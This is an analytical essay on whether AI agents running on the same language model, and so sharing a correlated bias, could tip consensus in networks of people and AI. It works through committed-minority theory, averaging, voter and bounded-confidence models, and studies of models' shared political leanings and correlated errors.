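# Can AI agents with a shared bias tip opinion in networks of people and AI?

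## The question, the argument and the basic terms

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views and habits change in a group whose members are repeatedly exposed to those of others. One of its central ideas is the committed minority, a set of members who make up less than half of the group, all hold the same position and never give it up. Such a minority can sometimes overturn what everyone else agrees on. Researchers developed the idea for groups of people. In *The emergence of consensus*, Baronchelli (2018) mentions revolutions, new slang and passing fashions as changes that observers have traced to groups that started small.

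The same idea may now apply to AI agents, which are language models that post, reply or choose in a network on their own, as a person would. Many of these agents run on the same few models, so they may lean the same way on a question. If their positions also stay fixed, the consensus among people who share a forum or work group with them could drift towards the models' leaning.

In a laboratory experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had 24 participants describe a single tangram, an abstract figure that different people see as different things, over 40 rounds. In each round, a computer paired the participants at random, and both partners wrote a description without seeing the other's. Each then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The participants were given no vocabulary and never learned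 who their partners were, so any shared way of describing the figure had to develop through these short exchanges.

Some of the participants are AI agents. Chen and colleagues ran groups with 0, 3, 8, 12 and 18 of them, and in the main experiment all the agents used one model from the Qwen family. In the group with eight agents, the 16 people each have their own habit of description, so one sees a rabbit where another sees a dancer. The agents may all have much the same habit because the same training produced it. Chen and colleagues call this a shared linguistic prior. In general, a prior is the position an agent leans towards before it hears from anyone else, and priors are correlated when they lean the same way across many agents. Eight of each person's 23 possible partners are agents, so about a third of the descriptions a person reads may lean the same way, while the rest vary. The question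 is whether the people end up describing the figure the agents' way.

A mixed network is a set of people and AI agents who see and respond to one another like this. AI can also shape opinion without being a member of the network, by changing the communication between people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) study tools that polish a person's post before others read it, or explain a post to its readers.

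### What an opinion-dynamics model contains

A model of opinion dynamics has four parts: agents, the links between them, the positions they can hold, and a rule for changing position. In the literature, an agent is any member of a network, human or not, so the "AI" in "AI agent" distinguishes AI members from human ones.

Links determine who can influence whom. In the simplest network, everyone can meet everyone else, as in the tangram game. Real networks have links between only some people, and influence often runs one way, from an account to its followers. Links can also have weights. Tsirtsis and colleagues write $W_{ij}$ for the strength of person $j$'s influence on person $i$. The weights of the influences on each person add up to 1, so they divide a fixed amount of influence among that person's contacts.

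*Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists several formats for positions: a yes or no, a point on a survey scale, a number between 0 and 1, or one of several unordered options. The tangram game uses free text, which older models could hardly handle. The format matters because a number can change gradually, while a yes can only switch to a no.

The update rule determines how an agent changes position after seeing the positions of others. Under an averaging rule, a person at 0.2 who gives equal weight to their own view and to that of a contact at 0.8 moves to 0.5. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analyse a different rule, in which each person remembers the last few opinions they heard and holds whichever occurs most often. Someone who remembers three opinions and has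 heard B, B, B still says B after hearing one A, and switches to A after hearing a second. The first A has no visible effect, whereas averaging would move the person a little at every encounter. This difference in how individuals respond strongly affects whether a whole group changes gradually or all at once.

Starnini and colleagues also describe rules that push people apart, under which a person who receives a message far from their own view moves even further from the message. The same rule may lead to different outcomes depending on whether agents update one by one or all together.

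A committed agent influences others but never changes its own position. Other authors call it a "zealot", "inflexible" or "stubborn agent". The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the position held by the rest in a given setting. A tipping point is the share at which a small increase in committed agents produces a large, abrupt change in the whole network.

In a mixed network, "overturns" should describe a change in the people's opinions. Wyse and Foxall start every uncommitted person at B, add a committed minority at A, and say that the convention has tipped when B no longer has a majority among the *uncommitted*. If everybody were counted instead, a group of 24 with ten committed AI agents at A would need only three of its 14 people to switch for A to hold a majority of 13, although eleven people would still be at B. Counting the agents' own positions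 therefore makes an AI takeover of opinion look much easier than it is.

Strictly, consensus means that all members of a group hold the same position, but Starnini and colleagues note that in real societies it only ever means that positions are similar enough by some chosen measure. Chen and colleagues, for example, turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the similarity over all pairs of participants in the last round. Starnini and colleagues compare a population in which 85% say no and 15% say yes with one in which 80% are neutral and the rest split evenly between yes and no. The first has the larger majority, but opinions in the second are closer together overall, so which population has more consensus depends on the measure.

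Two further distinctions matter for AI agents. The first is Baronchelli's, between local consensus among neighbours in a network and global consensus across all or most of it. A network can have widespread local consensus without global consensus. The second is between what people say and what they think. Someone may use the group's phrase, or stay quiet about a view, only because the group seems to expect it. Experiments that record descriptions or posts therefore measure public positions, and private ones may change later or not at all.

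### Conventions and opinions

Most of the evidence for tipping concerns conventions, which are one kind of position. A convention is a choice that people benefit from making because others make it too, such as using the same name for a thing. An opinion is a view on a question, whether or not people are rewarded for agreeing with others.

The philosopher David Lewis published an account of conventions in 1969 that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can match them in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to either Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither cares which restaurant it is, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't.

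Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this sort. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and wants the last person to conform if all the rest do. There must also be an incompatible alternative that they would have wanted everyone to follow if the others had been following it instead. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The condition about an alternative reflects the fact that conventions are arbitrary, as with greetings, where some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works.

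People can form a convention without first agreeing to it. In David Hume's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men in a rowing boat come to row in time without promising each other anything. People also came to call junk email "spam" without a committee choosing the name.

This structure makes conventions good candidates for tipping. Suppose each player in a naming game earns 1 for matching their partner and nothing otherwise. If a share *p* of your possible partners say A, then saying A earns you *p* on average and saying B earns 1 − *p*. Saying B therefore earns more while most people say B, but saying A earns more once A's share passes one half. A committed minority well below one half can start the switch to A, because people judge by the few partners they have met lately. Some will by chance have met mostly people who say A, and when they switch, everyone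 else becomes more likely to meet A and switch too.

People don't have this incentive to coordinate when they form opinions. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that is a useful counterpart to the tangram game. They place people and AI agents on a five-by-five grid and ask them to choose and revise statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. A participant may have reasons for a view on such a topic that don't depend on what the neighbours choose. People do conform in their opinions, and arguments can persuade them, but disagreeing with the whole neighbourhood about abortion does not in itself make someone fail at a joint task, such as meeting for dinner.

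A critical mass measured for conventions does not necessarily apply to opinions. In *Tipping points in social convention*, Baronchelli reports on people who coordinate in an artificial system of conventions, and expects the required critical mass to vary with features of the social setting. Whether people are rewarded for matching each other seems to be about as large a difference between settings as there could be.

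The modelling literature makes it easy to miss the difference between a convention and an opinion. Wyse and Foxall define a social convention as the opinion that the majority holds. This is harmless in their model, where A and B are only labels, but confusing elsewhere. Real cases can also be mixed. Some philosophers argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees, so that most practices are at least a little conventional. A forum's usual word for a disputed group of people is partly a convention, since readers have to understand it, and partly an opinion about that group. AI agents may well have more effect on mixed cases like this than on pure opinions, though that is a guess from the structure of the problem.

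### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a shared AI bias could tip a mixed network runs as follows.

1. Many of the AI agents in the network share a prior.
2. They keep to it when others disagree.
3. Their effective share exceeds the critical mass of the setting.
4. People respond to them much as they respond to people.

Therefore the consensus moves to the AI prior.

Agents that share a prior and keep to it are in effect a committed minority, even if nobody told them to be one. The other two premises are that this minority is big enough to tip opinion and that findings about human minorities apply to it. The argument also depends on people starting with a different consensus and on the interaction lasting long enough for a change to spread.

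Agents might not share a prior if they run on different models with different leanings, or if their operators give them instructions that make them lean differently. Even copies of one model have no common leaning if the model picks A half the time and B half the time. Agents from rival companies might still lean the same way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest overlapping training data from the internet as a possible cause.

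An agent can begin with a strong leaning and drop it as soon as someone objects, so whether agents keep to their prior is a separate question. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models agents with two quantities, a bias of their own and a tendency to follow the majority. If the tendency to follow the majority is stronger, the premise is false, and the agents will end up repeating whatever the people already believe. The two can also work together, because an agent that follows the majority may look firm when surrounded by copies of the same model but give way when it is alone among people. Real agents probably give way sometimes, so the premise has to be that they do so rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the model of influence.

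The effective share is AI agents' share of the influence on people, given how often people see them and how much people trust them. It can differ a lot from their share of accounts. Suppose agents hold one account in ten and post five times as often as people, and readers see posts at random. Then about 36% of the posts readers see come from agents. If readers give an agent's post half the weight of a person's, the effective share falls to about 22%. The premise is false if the agents are too few, too rarely seen or too little trusted in the setting. It is also false, whatever the agents' share, if the setting has no critical mass, as in models where influence grows smoothly with the number of committed agents. The agents could still shift opinion there in proportion to their share, but opinion would not tip.

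The fourth premise concerns whether people apply the same update rule to agents as to each other. It doesn't cover a plain discount on whatever an AI says, because that already lowers the effective share. But people might move *away* from a view once they learn that an AI holds it. They might also treat the agreement of a hundred agents on one model as a single voice, reasoning that they are one source. Either habit would make thresholds from human groups a poor guide. So would unusual deference to AI, though this would make the conclusion easier to reach.

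The four premises don't require a purpose, so a propaganda campaign with thousands of fake accounts could satisfy them, and so could a few thousand unrelated companies that each deploy a helpful assistant on the same popular model. Chen and colleagues stress that a mixed group's convention can shift without any single exchange being coercive or manipulative. Baronchelli distinguishes consensus brought about by an authority, a leader or a broadcaster from "spontaneous" consensus, which emerges as individuals interact without aiming at global agreement. Agents on one model have features of both. They meet people one at a time, as other members do, and none of them need be aiming at a consensus. But they have a common source, as a broadcaster's audience does, and whoever trains the model has set, perhaps without noticing, what they will all lean towards.

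The argument also does not require the shared prior to be wrong. The question of truth hardly arises for a convention such as a name. Swapping the labels A and B throughout Wyse and Foxall's model would leave every result unchanged, so a committed minority needs the same critical mass whether its claim is true or false. This may not hold for opinions about matters of fact, because people may find true claims easier to check and defend, and the model's rule, which works only on labels, does not include this. How much this protects people from false claims depends on how often they check.

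## Correlated priors: what it means for AI agents to share a bias

The argument's first premise is that many AI agents share a prior. They can do so in two ways, and researchers can measure one carefully and still miss the other.

Suppose two hypothetical models answer yes-or-no questions. Copies of the first answer yes 90% of the time, whatever the question. Copies of the second answer yes 90% of the time on half of all questions and 10% of the time on the other half. If 1,000 copies of either model answer a single question, about 900 will give the same answer. Averaged over many questions, though, the first model leans strongly towards yes, while the second has no lean. Copies of the second model still share their deviations from its 50% average, because they are all more likely to answer yes on some questions and less likely on others.

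Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s lean on a question, on a scale from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). It has three parts:

$$x_i = m + c + e_i$$

Here $m$ is the agents' average lean across all questions, $c$ is the deviation they share on this question, and $e_i$ is agent $i$'s own deviation. When many agents speak, only the $e_i$ cancel, since some agents deviate one way and some the other. People who discuss one question with the agents encounter $m + c$ and cannot tell the two apart. The split matters more for predicting what the agents will do. The direction they usually push can be predicted from $m$, but $c$ can produce a strong push on a particular question that could not be predicted from $m$.

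Agents can share a bias without any contact with each other. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between independent samples from one model to some questions being harder for the model than others. As the number of samples grows, their most common answer to a question converges on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right.

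### How many independent voices

How much the deviations cancel depends on $r$, the correlation between the total deviations ($c + e_i$) of any two agents. It is 0 if they deviate independently and 1 if they always deviate together. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one agent's deviation. The variance of the average lean of $n$ agents then adds up $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, and divides the total by $n^2$:

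$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

Independent agents would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. So the correlated agents' average varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent agents, which we get by setting $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

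This is the effective number of independent agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula for agents that are each right or wrong, and notes that it is exact only if every pair has the same correlation. Otherwise it is an approximation.

Suppose 1,000 agents each deviate by about 0.5 on the scale from −1 to +1. If $r = 0$, their average typically deviates by only 0.016, because the deviations nearly cancel out. If $r = 0.3$, the effective number of agents is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3, and the average typically deviates by 0.27. Adding another 1,000 agents would change almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, a limit that *Cognitive Cells* (2026) derives for populations of small language models. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most studies would be too small to detect, reduces the effective number of 1,000 agents to about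 91.

The average lean $m$ does not appear in these formulas, and adding agents does not cancel it. If the same 1,000 agents have an average lean of 0.2 and $r = 0$, their average is within a few hundredths of 0.2 on every question, so more agents only make the push more reliable. With $r = 0.3$, the average is still 0.2 over many questions, but on roughly a quarter of them it leans the other way (if the deviations follow a bell curve). A large effective number can therefore be falsely reassuring. Copies of the model that says yes to every question with 90% probability have $r = 0$ and count as 1,000 independent agents, even though about 900 of them say yes to any given question.

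The effective number measures how much the agents cancel each other out, not how much they post. A thousand agents that count as 3.3 independent voices still write a thousand agents' worth of messages. Their agreement provides about as much evidence as three independent opinions. The small number is also a concern for a forum that might tip, because it means that most of those messages can push the same way at once.

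### Agreement through coordination

Agents also act alike when they coordinate, for instance when an operator gives them all the same plan. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated shared priors from one kind of coordination in an experiment with 301 people and 16 language models. Everyone answered twelve requests, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", without communicating. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, and some were rewarded for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

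| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The column without a reward shows what the agents share before they have any reason to match. The rise in the next column comes from reasoning about what the partner will probably say. When asked for a positive number, the models chose 1 5.8% of the time without a reward and 78.8% of the time when they were rewarded for matching.

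The last column is the most worrying for a mixed network. Copies of a model matched more than a quarter of the time even when they had a reason not to, and copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93% of the time. It seems an agent can't fully escape a shared prior just by trying to be different, because its copies try to be different in the same way.

A moderator who suspects a coordinated campaign can look for a common operator, shared instructions or messages between accounts, but correlated priors leave no such traces. Correlated priors also differ from a bias that arises only as agents interact, because a prior exists before the interaction.

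### Agreement on correct answers

Two agents that both say Paris is the capital of France may agree only because it is true, so their agreement is little evidence of a shared bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, which suggests that errors could become more correlated as models improve.

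People are a more informative comparison than random guessing, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them together too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An error was any departure from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Across this and two other sets of questions, the models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while panels of people counted as 4.0 to 5.8.

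Kohli's measure suits the question of tipping fairly well. Many of the sentence pairs have no indisputable answer, so an error often just means that a model disagreed with most people. All nine models did so on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Most of these models are at least a generation behind the current ones, but newer models may be more correlated if Kim and colleagues are right about accuracy.

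### Agreement in style

Language models also sound alike, though this does not prove that they think alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, much as in the tangram experiment, with a maximum score of 1. For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

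Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the scores overstate how much the answers converge. Two answers to the same request score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a length and a chatty tone. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore less striking than it looks beside the score for answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so shared topic, length and tone don't explain all of the similarity.

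Schaeffer and colleagues examined the ideas more directly by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The models therefore share a strong prior here, in substance and not just in tone. It is unclear whether people would be more original, because "time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

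Similar prose is weak evidence that agents share an opinion, because two agents can argue for opposite policies in the same polished style. Some conventions, however, are about wording. In the tangram game, a style of description is itself a position, and Chen and colleagues found that the agents' descriptions were far more alike than people's before the game began.

### Shared political leanings

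A shared lean would matter most on political questions, which researchers have also studied most closely. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models landed in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3% on Barmettler's scale) than politicians of the same party do (88.6%). Whether a model came from China or the West, or had open weights, made no detectable difference. Other studies from 2026 found a similar lean. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test based on role-play, seven of eight models, all but Grok, scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). *Issue Bias in Generative AI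 Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six chatbots before the 2026 Swedish election, found that their texts tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats.

This looks like a large $m$ that most of the industry shares. But Barmettler also gave models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote, and the left-wing lean did not carry over. Most of the eight models that answered agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Two models leaned towards voting no, whether a proposal was progressive or conservative. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral 40, much like the invented model that gives one answer to everything. The language used also affected the votes, with Llama voting yes on 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian.

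So it's probably a mistake to speak of *the* prior of a model. A prior belongs to a model together with a question, a wording and a language, and someone who wants to know whether agents could tip a debate about a local tax should ask them about that tax. They should also ask the people. GPT-5.4 sided with the actual majority of Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 referendums, and however many agents share such a prior, they can't overturn a consensus that they already agree with. (The model may have remembered some of the results. For the models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant drop on votes held after their release, but there were few of those.)

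It is still unclear why models from rival companies lean the same way. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a finding that most of the political content in English training data leans left. Barmettler suspects the lean comes from the later stage of training, when developers tune a model to be helpful and harmless, because Chinese and Western models ended up with the same lean. I don't think this settles the question, since both groups of models were probably trained on much of the same internet text. The cause matters little to whether agents can tip opinion, though it matters to people who hope to change the lean.

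### Personas, rival models and users' instructions

Few agents are bare copies of a model. An agent may have a persona, a memory or a user with views, and any of these could in principle break the correlation.

Giving agents different personas makes their opinions somewhat more varied. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 questions on which people tend to disagree, with personas ranging from none to a 150-word biography. With the full biography, the average distance between the opinions in the answers grew by 13.6%. On most models, a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of this gain, and further demographic detail sometimes reduced it. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, had almost no effect. Personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when agents answered alone, but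 by only 15% when five agents discussed the question.

These figures measure how far the agents spread out, not which side they took. Twenty personas might give twenty different reasons for the same conclusion, which would lower $r$ and leave $m$ unchanged. The spread may also differ from that of real people. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), 1,200 agents with 24 different profiles judged the mood of city photographs. Agents with the same profile agreed closely, but the profiles differed little from one another. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared the gaps between personas with the gaps between the human groups they were supposed to represent, and found a weak or negative correlation for most models and tasks. Agents that run on one model with different personas should therefore be assumed to share a bias until someone has checked their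 answers on the question at hand.

Different models trained on similar data also share a bias, though less than copies of one model do, and the size of the gap depends on the task. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to name a city or a colour, copies gave matching answers 58% of the time and different models 37%. In Kohli's panel, errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies (0.39) as between models from the same company (about 0.44), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. These results limit how much we can expect mixing models to reduce shared bias.

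The best evidence against a shared bias comes from agents that act for different users. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained for them as buyers and sellers. The outcomes were, if anything, more varied than when people bargained directly, and they depended on the identity and traits of whoever had written the instructions. The Swedish study likewise found that chatbots generally argued for or against a party when told to. If users tell their agents what to say, the agents mostly pass on the users' disagreements, and the first premise fails.

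But a user's instructions guide an agent only on what they cover. Ballestero and colleagues gave agents a clear instruction and rewarded them for choosing different cities, but the agents still matched far more often than people did, because the instruction left the choice of city to them. If a user asks an agent to "keep our neighbourhood forum lively", the agent will presumably use the model's default view on any issue the user didn't mention, such as a new cycle lane.

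Memory is the least understood of the three. *Cognitive Cells* predicts that agents with different memories, prompts or temperatures will be less correlated, but leaves the experiment for later. Kohli found that changing the temperature left the effective number unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, from 2.2 to 1.9. Rewording the prompt had no effect either, but Kohli gave all nine models the same new wording, so this doesn't show whether giving each a different prompt would make them less correlated. I suspect memory works much like instructions. An agent that has spent months reading its user's complaints about traffic may well take the user's side on the cycle lane, but still give the same answer as every other copy of its model on a subject they have never discussed.

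## Models in which influence grows smoothly

Several of the field's oldest update rules have no critical mass, so the argument's third premise fails under them. With these rules, a committed minority of any size has an effect, and the effect at any given time grows gradually with the minority's size.

In a hypothetical neighbourhood forum debating a cycle lane, everyone reads everyone else. Positions run from 0 (against the lane) to 1 (for it), and all the people start at 0. A share $p$ of the members are AI agents that stay at 1.

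### Averaging

The simplest rule carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, every person moves to the average position in the forum. If the people are at $x_t$, that average is

$$x_{t+1} = p + (1-p)\,x_t$$

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the gap that remains between the people and the agents:

$$1 - x_{t+1} = (1-p)(1 - x_t)$$

So each round closes a share $p$ of the remaining gap. With 5% agents, people are at 0.05 after one round and 0.0975 after two, and they pass the halfway point in round 14. With 25% agents they pass it in round 3, and with 1% they pass it in round 69 or 70.

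In all three cases the people eventually reach 1, and the size of the minority affects only how long this takes. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) finds the same in a model where people respond only to their neighbours. If all the stubborn agents share one opinion, everyone else converges on it, whatever they believed at first. One agent is therefore enough to win over such a forum eventually. But among a million members, it would need about 700,000 rounds to close half the gap, so its influence in practice depends on how long the debate lasts.

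In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built an averaging rule into simulated debates. Twenty language-model agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. The researchers stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model, and used the model only to turn numbers into comments and comments back into numbers. As they raised the share of committed agents from 5% to 40%, the average opinion of the other agents rose smoothly with all four models they tried. We can learn little from this about how language models respond to each other, because the researchers chose the averaging rule and had proved that it cannot produce a tipping point.

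Their runs without committed agents are more informative. Opinions started at an average of 0.50, but easily persuaded agents converged on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Both models distorted opinions in one direction as they wrote or read comments, and the distortions added up over the rounds. Even small distortions can therefore shift opinion a lot if they persist and nothing counteracts them. When some agents were strongly attached to their initial opinions, the group stayed close to what the theory predicts.

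### Averaging with attachment to a first view

Real groups rarely reach complete agreement. The psychologist Robert Abelson found that a very broad class of models nevertheless ends in it, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division, as *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts. One answer, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, is that people keep giving some weight to the view they started with. Person $i$ gives weight $s_i$ to the opinions of others and $1 - s_i$ to their own initial view $u_i$:

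$$x_i(t+1) = s_i \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1 - s_i)\,u_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the person's openness to others. At $s_i = 1$ the rule is DeGroot's, and an agent with $s_i = 0$ is committed. In the forum, all the people have $u_i = 0$ and, for simplicity, the same openness $s$, so the rule becomes

$$x_{t+1} = s\,[\,p + (1-p)\,x_t\,]$$

People stop moving when $x_{t+1}$ equals $x_t$. Calling that position $x^*$ and solving for it gives

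$$x^* = \frac{sp}{1 - s(1-p)}$$

With $s = 0.8$, a share of 5% moves people 0.04 / 0.24, or about 17%, of the way, and a share of 25% moves them halfway. The table shows how far people move for other values.

| Openness $s$ | 1% agents | 5% agents | 10% agents | 25% agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 49% | 66% | 83% |
| 1 (DeGroot) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

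Most of the movement comes from people influencing each other. At openness $s = 0.8$, the 5% of agents move people only 4% of the way toward the agents' position in the first round. People then also move each other closer to the agents, and over many rounds the total shift grows to about four times the direct effect. Because this repeated influence depends on openness, raising $s$ from 0.8 to 0.95 with 5% agents has about the same effect as raising the agents' share to 25% with $s$ still at 0.8.

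A vote could make this gradual change look like tipping. If everyone votes for the lane once their position passes 0.5, then at $s = 0.8$ the result flips from unanimous rejection to unanimous approval as the agents' share passes 25%. Opinions just below and just above that share are almost identical, so the jump comes from the yes-or-no vote. In a real forum, people would differ in openness and in their initial views, so they would cross 0.5 at different shares of agents and the vote would change gradually too.

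Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, people's opinions shift quickly and then level off. With 5% agents and $s = 0.8$, the first ten rounds produce about 94% of the total shift. If the agents leave, people drift back to 0, whereas under DeGroot's rule they stay where they are. A short experiment can easily fail to distinguish the two rules. After three rounds with 5% agents, people are at 0.14 under DeGroot's rule and 0.09 under Friedkin and Johnsen's, but after 50 rounds they are at 0.92 and 0.17.

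There is fairly good evidence, by the standards of the field, that people behave roughly like this. The 2017 tutorial reports that experiments have validated the model for small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's remark that no other model of opinion change has gone through such a consistent series of tests on people. It is less clear whether the model holds for a forum with thousands of members, where people may forget their first view or lose interest in it. Results for AI agents conflict. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found a reasonable fit for most of the models it tested, but in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) stubborn agents mostly broke up agreement without winning the others over.

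### Copying

People cannot average their opinions when the only positions are yes and no. In the voter model, each person occasionally copies the position of someone chosen at random. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) added committed agents on both sides.

Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the shares of the whole forum committed to A and B, and let $f$ be the uncommitted share. Of the uncommitted, a fraction $y$ currently hold A. An uncommitted person at B switches on copying someone at A, which has probability $z_A + fy$. One at A switches with probability $z_B + f(1-y)$. The split is stable when equally many people switch each way:

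$$(1-y)(z_A + fy) = y\,[\,z_B + f(1-y)\,]$$

The term $fy(1-y)$ appears on both sides, because uncommitted people convert each other equally often in both directions. Cancelling it leaves $(1-y)\,z_A = y\,z_B$, and so

$$y = \frac{z_A}{z_A + z_B}$$

If 5% of the forum are agents committed to A and 1% are people committed to B, about 83% of the others hold A in the long run. If the two committed groups are the same size, the others split evenly. If nobody is committed to B, everyone else ends up at A, as under DeGroot's rule. The agents' effect therefore depends heavily on how many people are committed to B. It also depends on how much people trust the agents. If people are only half as likely to copy an agent as to copy a person, the agents count as 2.5% of the forum instead of 5%, and the share holding A falls from 83% to 71%.

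Neither the initial consensus nor the number of uncommitted people affects the final split. The committed shares affect how long the network takes to reach it. With 6% committed in total, half of the change happens by the time each person has had about 12 chances to copy someone. With 0.6%, the change takes ten times as long, but the final split is the same.

A general reluctance to change does not protect the original consensus either. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026) gives people some probability of keeping their current position instead of copying someone else. This slows switching equally in both directions, so the final split stays the same. People in Friedkin and Johnsen's model hold out better because they are loyal to one particular view rather than to whichever view they currently hold.

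Individuals keep switching even when the average split is stable, so the split fluctuates around that average. Mobilia and colleagues found that when both sides have equal numbers of committed members, the size of these fluctuations depends on that number, not on the size of the population. By their formula, 50 committed members on each side typically keep the others within about five percentage points of an even split, whether the forum has a thousand members or a million. With just one on each side, every split is equally likely. A few people who never change their minds can therefore prevent a lasting consensus around the agents' position, but it takes more of them to keep most people on their side.

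### Ignoring distant views

Under the averaging rules, an extreme bias moves people further than a mild one. Agents at 0.5 would move the people in the cycle-lane forum half as far as agents at 1. This can change if people dismiss views too far from their own. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) studied such a rule in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, in which each person averages only over opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own.

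Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and all the people are at 0.3. Agents at 0.9 then have no effect, even if they make up 45% of the forum. Agents at 0.45 are within range, so the gap between them and the people shrinks by the factor $1 - p$ each round, just as under DeGroot's rule, and everyone ends up at 0.45. An AI bias that people find reasonable can therefore shift a consensus even when an outlandish one would have no effect. Researchers have measured mostly moderate political leanings in the main models, which makes those leanings more of a concern under this rule.

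An extreme view can still spread if people with intermediate positions pass it on. In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann (2014) spread 50 people evenly between 0 and 1, added a group of radicals fixed at 0.9, and counted how many people ended up with them. For some values of $\varepsilon$, larger groups won over fewer people. For others, a few radicals won over nobody, a somewhat larger group won over everybody, and a still larger one won over fewer.

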